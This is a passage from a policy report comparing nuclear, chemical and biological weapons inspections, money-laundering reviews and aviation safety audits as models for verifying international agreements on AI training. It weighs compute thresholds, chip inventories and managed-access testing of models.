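Iran and its critics disagree about who is to blame for the lost monitoring. At the Board in November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle kept the inspectors out (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran's ambassador replied that holding Iran responsible confuses cause and effect, according to Iranian state media (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Grossi had already taken his request for access to the Security Council in October (Al-Monitor,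 *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

Iran's legal duty is fairly clear, since the safeguards agreement has no clause that lets a state suspend it. But its fear that information about its nuclear sites will help its enemies is easy to understand. Iran had declared most of the sites that its enemies bombed, and it has objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. A government considering whether to declare its largest data centres has reason to worry about the same risk.

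### Detecting nuclear tests from far away

Some nuclear activity can be detected without anyone's permission. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions and provides for 337 monitoring facilities around the world to detect them. Most of these facilities are already working.

The network has four kinds of station. Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, underwater stations detect sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect very low-pitched sound in the air. Radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles and gases, and laboratories analyse the samples. The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which passes it on to member states.

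Analysts find the source of vibrations by comparing when they arrive at different stations. If vibrations travel at 8 km per second and reach station A a minute before station B, the source is 480 km closer to A. More stations narrow the location down to a small area. The vibrations may show only that something exploded, so analysts look for radioactive traces to learn whether the explosion was nuclear. They then run a model of the winds backwards to see where the traces came from.

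The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force because several of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. But states can host sensors on their own land and pay for a data centre without a treaty in force, so a preparatory organisation built the monitoring network anyway. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. On-site inspections cannot take place until the treaty is in force, and even then at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to approve each one.

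This is an encouraging precedent for AI, because governments could start monitoring long before they agree on binding limits. But AI training is harder to detect from a distance. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground for thousands of kilometres, while a data centre running a forbidden training run looks from outside like any other busy data centre. *AI needs trust*, a commentary from Australia's Lowy Institute, points to early results suggesting that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish training from other computing. Even if that works, someone would have to install the meters, and a data centre's owner could run other jobs to disguise the pattern.

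### Satellites, and thirty Americans at a factory gate

The United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other's compliance without an international agency. Their first agreements on nuclear missiles, in 1972, relied on national technical means (a state's own tools for watching others from outside, such as satellites and radar). The Soviets had rejected inspections because they feared spying. Both sides promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. Later treaties required the two countries to display certain missiles in the open.

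Satellites can't see through a factory roof, however. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km, but Soviet workers at Votkinsk assembled a permitted missile that resembled a banned one. So thirty American inspectors lived beside the factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Uppsala University, 2026). The Americans never went inside the factory, but they monitored the fence, measured any load big enough to hold a banned missile, and used an X-ray scanner when they had to.

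Arrangements like this protect secrets well, because inspectors learn what leaves a factory but almost nothing about how the factory works. They also reveal very little about activity elsewhere. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of secretly developing and testing a banned missile, and later withdrew from the treaty. Baker credits national technical means with the discovery. A later missile treaty, New START, did not use resident inspectors, reportedly because they were expensive and not very useful.

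### Would an "IAEA for AI" work?

Baker draws cautiously optimistic lessons for AI. The study considers only agreements that regulate the training of large models on thousands of specialised chips and are verified partly through mechanisms in the chips themselves. It concludes that the main foreseeable obstacles would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have overcome. This depends on engineers developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing their users' secrets, and on governments starting with a limited inspection system that they can expand when the political will exists.

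There is good historical evidence for the second condition. The IAEA began with research reactors, moved on to all declared facilities, and only then looked for secret ones. Early on, governments would have rejected unannounced inspections as a violation of their sovereignty. Governments have also let inspectors get close to their secrets. Under New START, Russian and American inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles through soft covers that hid the design.

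The first condition is the weakest because the engineering is unfinished. Baker, who did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, also compares the obstacles one at a time. Governments might accept the cost of inspections, the risk to secrets and the new laws separately but reject all three together, especially if they consider AI less dangerous than nuclear war.

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) matches 24 of the agency's tools with possible AI versions and discusses three in detail, without taking a position on whether to create an IAEA for AI. Krawec rates a public database of news, patents, company announcements and shipping records as highly feasible, since researchers could build one without anyone's consent. The IAEA collects new material for its own database twice a day, and analysts check the entries by hand.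 Voluntary reports from developers get a medium rating. Full hardware inventories for data centres, the equivalent of the lists that support a material balance, get a low rating because no institution has the power to demand them.

A database of public information would be the easiest of the three tools to build, but it would provide the weakest evidence. It might reveal a new data centre without showing what its owner trained there. Still, Krawec is right that the IAEA's strength lies in comparing sources. If a company declared 20,000 chips and shipping records showed 30,000 going to its address, an inspector could ask the company about the other 10,000.

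Nuclear safeguards methods work reasonably well for chips, because inspectors can count them, but not at all for software. A thief could copy a two-terabyte model in about 27 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits per second. Inspectors who drew up a material balance the next morning would find nothing missing, because the original would still be there. Environmental sampling has no good equivalent for software either, since uranium dust is very hard to clean up completely, while an operator can delete or forge a computer log.

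Centrifuges, like AI chips, have civilian uses. They can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, but a nuclear inspector can measure the enrichment. Uranium enriched to 4.5% is suitable for a reactor, and uranium enriched to 90% is suitable for a weapon. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so an AI inspector has to judge whether a capability is dangerous, and no instrument can measure that.

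Rapid change is a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear material. The physics of plutonium does not change, so the IAEA can keep its "significant quantity" of 8 kg indefinitely. Suppose an AI agency set its own significant quantity at 20,000 chips running for three months, and developers learned each year to train an equally capable model with a third of the compute. After two years, about 2,200 chips could train such a model in the same time. Each time the agency lowered its limit, it would have to inspect many more data centres.

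In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* ("Possibility of Creating an AI Equivalent of the IAEA Assessed", 2026), Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, argued that a comprehensive ban would be practically impossible to verify because advanced projects are secret and AI has huge numbers of users, spreads quickly and can be built into many other systems. He was giving his own view, not announcing Russian policy.

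He is probably right about a comprehensive ban, since no agency could inspect every phone and laptop. But the number of users matters much less if an agreement covers only the largest training runs, which need thousands of chips at one or a few sites. Nuclear inspectors don't check every hospital with a radiation source either. His point about secrecy is harder to answer, because the most worrying projects may well be military. The Lowy Institute commentary replies that Cold War negotiators faced the same problem and built tools to address it. That is fair, but they had decades to do so, and missiles were easier to count than computations.

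The Non-Proliferation Treaty imposes inspections mainly on states without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers it recognises opened only some of their civilian plants to inspectors, and did so voluntarily. An AI agreement that exempted the United States and China would leave out most of the leading developers, so the missile treaties are a closer model in this respect. Among the 33 treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, the parties to two-country agreements inspected each other in 95% of cases. Agreements among many countries used inspectors from an international organisation about half the time.

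The Uppsala researchers propose a new organisation for a worldwide AI treaty. It would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse a powerful rival or its friends. This is an attractive feature, but the trigger would need careful setting. If 1,000 data centres each had a 2% chance per month of an innocent anomaly, inspectors would have about 20 false alarms to investigate every month.

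## Chemical weapons inspections and the biological weapons treaty without them

Many ingredients of chemical weapons are ordinary industrial goods. Factories make plastics from phosgene, for example, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, still has a working inspection system, run by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The ingredients of biological weapons also have civilian uses, but the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. AI has something in common with both, so it matters why only one treaty has inspectors.

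### A broad ban and three lists

The chemical treaty treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or testing gas masks, and keeps only types and amounts that fit that purpose. In February 2026, five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died of poisoning with epibatidine, a frog toxin that is not on the treaty's lists. The OPCW's director-general replied that any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon if someone uses it to kill or harm people (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026).

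Inspectors can't visit every place that holds a toxic chemical. The chemical weapons treaty therefore has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which mainly determine who must file declarations and how closely inspectors check them.

| Category | Example | Civilian use | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Almost none outside research | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | 49 |
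| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Plastics | 10 |
| Other plants that make organic chemicals | None listed | Very many | 130 |

The last group is included because a plant that makes harmless chemicals may have equipment that could also make weapons. Companies send their declarations to their own government, which passes them to the OPCW.

The OPCW returns to Schedule 2 plants more often when the risk is higher. It selects Schedule 3 and unlisted plants for inspection using a computer program that makes a weighted random choice. The treaty caps the yearly inspections of these last two groups in any one country at three plus 5% of the country's plants, with a maximum of 20. A country with 40 such plants can receive at most five inspections a year, or one for every eight plants. A country with 1,000 can receive at most 20, or one for every 50. The cap favours countries with large chemical industries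 and probably helped to win their consent.

More than 4,000 unlisted plants are open to inspection, so at the 2025 rate inspectors would visit the average plant about once every 30 years. The OPCW planned 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but warned in March that travel costs and worsening security might prevent it from completing the 2026 plan.

### One inspection, from notice to report

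Suppose a company makes thiodiglycol for ink and declares that it produced 50 tonnes last year. That makes its plant open to inspection, since the threshold for this chemical is ten tonnes. The OPCW notifies the government at least 48 hours before inspectors reach the plant (120 hours for Schedule 3 and unlisted plants). Officials meet the inspectors at the airport, check their equipment and escort them to the site.

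Plant staff brief the inspectors for up to three hours on the layout, processes and safety rules. The inspectors then tour the production area and compare the company's records with its declaration. If the company declared 50 tonnes but bought enough raw material for 60, they ask what happened to the material for the other ten. They also look for signs that the plant has made a Schedule 1 chemical, such as protective equipment not needed to make ink.

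If the inspectors want a sample, plant staff take it while the inspectors watch. A portable instrument then separates the mixture and identifies its parts. Because the company may not want outsiders to learn its recipe, the inspectors can run the instrument's software in a blinded mode. This mode compares the sample with a library of relevant chemicals and shows only the matches, so the inspectors learn whether the sample contains a nerve agent and very little else.

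This is an example of managed access, which lets a company protect its secrets while answering the inspectors' question. The treaty's detailed rules for managed access apply to inspections of suspected cheating, but companies can take similar precautions during routine visits. Staff can put away papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or ask the inspectors to pick a few rooms at random rather than see them all. If a government keeps inspectors out of a room during an inspection of suspected cheating, it must make every reasonable effort to settle their concern another way.

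The drawback of blinding is that the software can recognise only the chemicals in its library. The schedules did not list the Novichok nerve agents until 2020, two years after one of them poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Until then, a test limited to scheduled chemicals would have missed them.

The team can stay for up to 96 hours. It gives the government its preliminary findings in writing within 24 hours of finishing and completes a factual report within ten days. The report, with any comments from the government, reaches the director-general within 30 days of the inspection. If doubts remain, the director-general asks the government to explain, and takes unresolved cases to the Executive Council of 41 governments.

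### Why nobody requests challenge inspections

Routine inspections cover only declared plants. To deal with hidden ones, the treaty lets any member request a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory. The inspected government has no right to refuse, and the Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The government may get as little as 12 hours' notice of the team's arrival in the country, but it can then delay entry to the site for up to 108 hours, during which inspectors can watch the exits.

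No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty in its early years but did not ask for an inspection. In April 2018, the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at Syrian sites that they linked to chemical weapons rather than request an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) discusses a question from Paul Walker of the environmental group Green Cross International, who asked why the Americans didn't send inspectors if they knew enough about the sites to bomb them.

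A government may fear that inspectors will find nothing. Suppose it is 90% sure that a site hides weapons, and that inspectors would have a 40% chance of finding them after a five-day delay. If they found nothing, the government should still be 84% sure, but the accused would present the result as proof of innocence. Requesting an inspection can also expose the accuser's intelligence sources and provoke a retaliatory request to inspect the accuser's own military sites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that states tend not to request these inspections when the suspect has a powerful protector, as Syria had in Russia.

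The possibility of a challenge inspection might still deter some cheating, but after 29 years without a request, a government with hidden weapons probably does not worry much about one.

### What Syria declared and what it hid

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Foreign ships removed the most dangerous of them in 2014, and inspectors eventually verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

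The declaration was false, however, and for over a decade inspectors could show this but could not find what was missing. They compared the declaration with samples, documents and interviews, and recorded 26 serious gaps and inconsistencies from 2014 onwards. Only seven had been resolved by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, and the organisation suspects that more than 100 others may have been involved.

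That changed after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government gave inspectors tens of thousands of pages of documents and helped them reach undeclared sites. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August. They had last verified the destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria in 2014, according to Ibrahim (2026), in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, a report by the Syrian state news agency. In early November inspectors identified equipment that may have served to make or use chemical weapons.

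Even a cooperative government can lose evidence. In August 2025, former officials told the OPCW that a military base near Aleppo held 75 undeclared cylinders. The OPCW asked the Syrian government to keep them there but postponed its visit because the area was unsafe. When inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said the cylinders had been removed on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, doubts a completely accurate declaration will ever be possible, according to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026).

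The penalties for the false declaration were mild and came slowly. In July 2020, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it had hidden. Syria did not comply, and the members suspended its voting rights in April 2021. They restored those rights in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

### Finding out who attacked

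Destroying Syria's declared stocks did not end the chemical attacks, partly because the government could use chlorine, which is easy to buy. The EU Non-Proliferation Consortium's *Current challenges posed by chemical weapons* concludes more generally that a regime can wage chemical warfare with industrial chemicals even after inspectors have supervised the destruction of its sarin and mustard gas.

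The OPCW therefore set up a fact-finding mission in 2014 to determine whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. A joint team with the UN named perpetrators until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018, OPCW members voted to create their own team to identify perpetrators. In its first report, in 2020, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had carried out several attacks in March 2017. This was the first time the OPCW's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. In its fifth report, in January 2026, the team concluded that a helicopter controlled by Syrian forces had dropped at least one gas cylinder on Kafr Zeita in 2016, injuring 35 people.

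Keeping attribution separate from plant inspections means that inspections can continue during a dispute over blame. But the attribution team's mandate covers only Syria. In Ukraine, OPCW experts confirmed the presence of CS, a tear gas that the treaty bans in warfare, but they have no mandate to identify who used it. The organisation has not investigated allegations from Sudan because no government has sent it a sufficiently substantiated request, and its secretariat has "no authority to act on its own initiative". Identifying culprits can also antagonise governments. Russia's delegate told the Security Council in June that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself", according to UN News.

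An international AI body would face a similar division of labour. As in the Medicare breach, investigators may learn from a victim's records what an AI agent did, but not what instructions it had.

### Why the biological treaty has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, also defines what it bans by purpose. States may not keep biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification, but they don't have to open any laboratory to inspectors. A state that suspects another can consult it, call a meeting of the members, or complain to the Security Council, where the suspect or its ally may have a veto.

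The negotiators left out verification for several reasons. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspections. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969, and many governments considered such weapons too slow and unpredictable to be of much use in war, so they thought cheating would gain little. Inspections also seemed nearly hopeless, because a weapons laboratory can be small and use the same equipment as a vaccine laboratory.

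The Soviet Union soon showed how much a state could hide. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian biotechnology organisation that secretly developed weapons as part of a wider programme employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. When British and American experts visited some of the laboratories in 1991, they saw large fermenters and chambers for testing explosives, but their hosts still denied making weapons.

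This history supports both sides of the argument about verification. A visit did not produce a confession, and a defector revealed more than any treaty procedure had. But the programme had tens of thousands of workers and whole factories, so inspectors with a right to return, take samples and interview staff would have had plenty to look for.

### The failed protocol and the argument since

In the 1990s, a group of government experts studied 21 possible verification measures and concluded that a combination of them could be useful. Governments then spent more than six years negotiating a protocol. The final draft, in 2001, would have required declarations from biodefence programmes and certain other laboratories. It would also have provided for short visits to a random selection of them and for investigations of suspected violations.

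The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed because they required consensus. US negotiators argued that the inspections would rarely catch a cheat and would expose the secrets of biodefence programmes and drug companies. Several other governments also disliked parts of the text but never had to say whether they would accept it.

Sceptics have a strong case that an inventory of vials proves very little, because a bacterium that divides every 30 minutes could in principle produce about 280 trillion descendants in a day. A laboratory could also destroy a culture before inspectors arrived. Finding dangerous pathogens wouldn't prove that a weapons programme existed either, since scientists need them to develop vaccines.

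Supporters reply that a weapons programme needs much more than a bacterial culture. In 1995, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, which feeds bacteria, and could not account for about 17 tonnes. Hospitals needed only a small fraction of the amount imported. Iraq soon admitted that it had made biological weapons. This is good evidence that inspectors can uncover a large programme, but the Security Council had given these inspectors sweeping powers after Iraq's military defeat, and few governments would accept such powers in peacetime.

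The lack of inspectors also hurts states that may be innocent. In 2022, Russia accused the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukraine, which the United States and Ukraine denied. Russia asked the Security Council for an investigation, but only China voted with it. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate alleged use of biological weapons, but this power does not extend to routine inspections of laboratories. In September 2025, Donald Trump promised a US-led effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system, without explaining how it would work.

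Governments returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. After its ninth session in August 2026, the group had only five negotiating days left to finish its report, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative. The report should cover seven areas, including compliance and verification. Delegates had made progress on a mechanism for reviewing new science but still disagreed sharply about restrictions on exports of biological materials and technology.

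The group met again in Geneva on 7 December. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told it that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The group's recommendations will go to a review conference in 2027. Even if the delegates agree, an inspection system is probably years away, since governments would still have to negotiate and fund one.

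### Is AI more like chemistry or biology?

One argument for modelling AI inspections on chemical ones is that the largest AI developers, like large chemical manufacturers, are known businesses with buildings, suppliers and commercial secrets. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new AI organisation modelled on the OPCW, especially in how it involves industry. Managed access would also suit AI. An inspector could run an agreed test on a company's model and see only the result, much as the blinded instrument hides a recipe. Like the instrument, a test for known dangers can miss a new one.

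Chemical companies also had reasons to support their treaty. They wanted to avoid association with poison gas, and the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined. Drug companies saw mostly risks in the biological protocol. AI developers might support a treaty if their countries' membership gave them easier access to chips or foreign markets.

Following the model of the chemical schedules, a treaty could ban building AI for biological attacks at any scale and use a compute threshold only to decide which developers inspectors visit. A small developer could then be exempt from routine inspection but still bound by the ban. If the threshold went out of date, governments could change it without renegotiating the ban.

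But an AI system's purpose is often harder to judge than a chemical's. A hidden tonne of sarin has no innocent explanation, while a laboratory that tests whether a model can hack a power station may be trying to make the model safer or to build a weapon. Biodefence research on how a pathogen spreads raises the same difficulty.

The comparison with biological weapons is strongest once a model leaves the laboratory. Someone can copy its weights, as a microbiologist can grow a culture, and a small team can adapt a copy on rented computers that no inspector knows about. Counting chips would not reveal the copying or the adaptation, nor would it reveal where people have taken their knowledge of how to train a model.

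For now, the chemical comparison fits the training of the largest models better, because that training needs expensive equipment at sites that are hard to hide. The biological comparison fits stolen or freely downloadable models. As developers learn to do more with less computing power, the biological comparison will fit more of the dangerous work. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons have not changed fundamentally, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

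The members of the Biological Weapons Convention have been unable to add inspections to it in more than 50 years. That is a good reason to include inspections, even weak ones, in the first AI treaty.

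## Reviews of money-laundering controls and aviation safety

Two international bodies review how well governments supervise private companies, rather than counting items such as warheads or chips. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, reviews controls on money laundering and terrorist financing. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how governments oversee air safety. Unlike UNESCO, both send outside experts to question officials and examine records. Neither can fine a government, but a bad result can harm the country because banks and foreign regulators act on it.

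### Forty recommendations, scored twice

FATF's standard consists of 40 Recommendations. Under these, governments should, for example, make banks identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, and be able to find out who really owns a company. The Recommendations are not a treaty, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them. FATF reviews its own members (39 in 2022), and nine regional bodies review most of the rest using the same method.

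Assessors give each country two sets of ratings. For technical compliance, they assess its laws and institutions and rate the country compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant on each Recommendation. For effectiveness, they rate it high, substantial, moderate or low on each of 11 outcomes, such as whether courts convict money launderers and whether criminals lose their profits.

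Suppose a country requires every company to register its real owner. To judge whether that law works, an assessor would ask the police how often they use the register, how long a search takes and how many of the names turn out to be false.

Under the assessment method of FATF (2024), the assessed country has to show that its system is effective. If it doesn't provide evidence, assessors "can only conclude that the system is not effective". This rule would be valuable in AI reviews because a government or company could no longer improve its result by withholding records.

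Countries' scores for their laws and for effectiveness can be very different. FATF (2022) reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, but that only 10% supervised banks and other businesses effectively. On company ownership, 52% had adequate laws and 9% were getting good results. These figures somewhat exaggerate the gap, because FATF updated the scores for laws as countries improved them but took the effectiveness scores from the original evaluations. Still, progress has been slow. A later FATF report found that 69% of assessed jurisdictions had major or structural deficiencies in investigating, prosecuting and convicting people who finance terrorism, according to AML Intelligence's *Majority of countries deficient in countering terrorist financing* (2025).

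### How an evaluation works

A team usually has five or six assessors, mostly from FATF members, including at least one expert each in law, finance and law enforcement. Under FATF's procedures, the country has until seven months before the visit to submit its laws and an account of its risks. The assessors also ask other governments whether the country answers their requests for help, so it can't easily hide a failure to cooperate.

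The visit lasts about 13 to 16 working days, nine or ten of them spent in meetings. Assessors can meet banks and other private organisations without officials in the room if they think officials would inhibit the discussion. The host must guard against listening devices in the team's meetings. On the last day, the assessors give officials a written summary of their main findings.

Turning the findings into a final report then takes at least 29 weeks. The country comments on two drafts and meets the assessors to discuss any remaining disagreements. Three reviewers from outside the assessors' countries check the draft for quality and consistency, but they can't change it. All members receive the report six weeks before the plenary, FATF's decision-making meeting, where they usually debate it for three or four hours.

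The plenary can change the assessors' text only by consensus, so a country's allies can't raise its scores on their own. The rule also makes it hard to correct a draft that is too generous.

A country with good results reports on its own progress three years after the debate. Experts from other countries analyse the progress of a country with weaker results. The worst performers go to a separate review group, for instance if they are partially compliant or non-compliant on at least 15 of the 40 Recommendations, or if their effectiveness is low for at least six of the 11 outcomes. They generally get a year to fix the problems. If a country doesn't, and its financial system is large enough to matter, FATF asks its leaders to commit to an action plan and publishes its name on the "grey list".

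A separate "black list" covers the most serious cases, currently Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and to make their banks apply extra checks to business with Myanmar.

### Monaco's 28 months on the list

In December 2022, a regional body of the Council of Europe adopted an evaluation of Monaco that found serious weaknesses in its money-laundering controls. Monaco passed new laws and created a new authority to supervise banks and analyse suspicious transactions, but FATF still put it on the grey list in June 2024. Most of the remaining steps in its action plan concerned enforcement. Monaco had to ask other countries more often to seize criminals' assets, give its judges and prosecutors more resources, and impose penalties severe enough to deter money laundering.

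Two years later, FATF gave the reforms a preliminary pass (Tanti, 2026, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*). Before FATF removes a country from the grey list, its procedures require a team of at least five people to visit and determine whether the reforms are in place and likely to last. The visit normally takes two days, and the team's members have already followed the country's progress for months. Monaco was still on the list in mid-October 2026 (NEWS.MC, 2026, *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?*), and FATF removed it on 30 October (Brodie, 2026, *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality*).

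FATF removed Bulgaria, Ivory Coast and the Democratic Republic of the Congo from its grey list on the same day. It also warned Vietnam about slow reform, according to Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*.

By October 2024, FATF had publicly listed 112 countries and territories, and 85 of them had made the necessary reforms and come off its lists, according to *"Black and grey" lists* by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence unit. This is good evidence that governments respond to listing, but it doesn't show how much money laundering fell.

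### How banks turn a list into pressure

FATF does not ask banks to apply extra checks to grey-listed countries, but many do, partly because their regulators expect them to take the list into account. After the October changes, the US Treasury's financial crime unit told American banks to consider FATF's position on listed countries when they review their policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

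The political scientist Julia Morse, who also worked on the AI verification report by Harack and colleagues, calls this "unofficial market enforcement" in *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022). Banks need to judge the risk of doing business in many countries, and a FATF listing is a credible signal that takes little effort to use. Banks respond to a listing by asking customers from that country for more documents, charging them more or turning them away. Local banks and businesses then press their government to get off the list. Morse found that listed countries were quicker to make terrorist financing a crime.

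A bank might go further than FATF intended because the extra checks can cost more than an account earns. If, for example, a small foreign bank's account earns a large bank $40,000 a year and the checks cost $50,000, the large bank will probably close the account, even if it has no evidence of wrongdoing. It will keep an account that earns $1 million. Small customers are therefore more likely to lose their accounts, though they may have nothing to do with money laundering.

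Estimates of the total cost vary. The best known is in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund. They compared capital flows to 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. Listed countries often have other problems that deter investors, so they used machine learning to choose which of many economic and political factors to control for. On average, listing was associated with a fall in capital inflows equal to 7.6% of GDP.

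Other researchers found smaller effects. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki (2016) studied international payment messages between banks and found that grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, with no change in the number they sent. A 2017 study of cross-border banking by Olga Balakina, Angelo D'Andrea and Donato Masciandaro found no effect on average. The three studies measured different things, and a country about to be listed may already be losing investors for reasons that none of the models include. The 7.6% figure is probably too high for a country like Monaco, which wasn't in the sample and is much richer than the countries that were. Finance ministers may still worry about a listing even though the size of its effect is uncertain.

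Morse's evidence is strongest for new laws, which is also where FATF's scores have improved most. Banks can see whether a country is on a list, but they can't easily judge how effective its prosecutors are. Market pressure will improve practice only if the reviewers require that improvement before they take a country off the list, as they did with Monaco.

### Aviation safety audits

ICAO audits the governments of its 193 member states. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the audits cover the laws, resources and other capacities that a government uses to apply international standards, but not airlines or airports.

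Auditors work through several hundred "protocol questions", such as whether the aviation authority has enough qualified inspectors and whether it checks an airline properly before certifying it. Before the on-site audit, the state answers the questions and submits evidence. During the audit, the auditors interview officials and examine the records behind the answers. They may also visit an airline to see whether the government's inspectors carried out the checks recorded in their files. The state then has to propose a plan for correcting each failure.

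The "effective implementation" score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer:

score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

If 700 questions apply to a state and 490 of its answers are satisfactory, it scores 70%. The questions cover eight "critical elements" of oversight, which range from basic legislation to the continuing surveillance of airlines and the resolution of safety problems. Every question counts equally, so a state with small gaps in every area can get the same score as one that has excellent laws but rarely inspects planes.

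ICAO has a separate warning for urgent problems, called a significant safety concern. It generally means that a government has let an airline or other operator keep its certificate without meeting the minimum requirements, which creates an immediate risk. The warning means that the government's supervision is too poor to ensure that airlines and aircraft are safe. It doesn't necessarily mean that any particular airline or aircraft is unsafe, according to ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*.

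Other states can then act, because the Chicago Convention of 1944 requires them to recognise a country's aircraft certificates and pilots' licences only if these meet ICAO's minimum standards. In early 2015, auditors found serious faults in how Thailand certified airlines, and Japan and South Korea then blocked new flights by Thai carriers. ICAO published its warning in June. In December, after its own assessment, the US aviation regulator downgraded Thailand's rating, which stopped Thai airlines from opening new routes to the United States. Thailand had to certify its airlines again. ICAO lifted its warning in October 2017, but the US regulator did not restore the country's rating until 2025.

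Public scores make this pressure easier to apply. By mid-2008 every member state had agreed to publish something from its audit, whether a full report or only a one-page chart (Flight Safety Foundation, 2008). Anyone can now compare countries' scores on ICAO's website. The results of ICAO's security audits remain confidential, presumably because a list of weaknesses would help terrorists.

### Do better scores mean fewer crashes?

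Indonesia made one of the largest improvements, raising its score from about 45% in 2014 to about 80% in 2017. The EU, which had banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007, lifted its last restrictions in June 2018. Four months later, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

This doesn't prove that the score was wrong. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including maintenance errors and the design of Boeing's flight-control software, which the American regulator had approved. The United States had one of the world's most respected aviation authorities and a score well above the global average. After a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, congressional investigators found that the regulator had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees and had not properly understood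 the software. Questions about the number of inspectors or the text of the regulations would not have revealed the fault in the aircraft.

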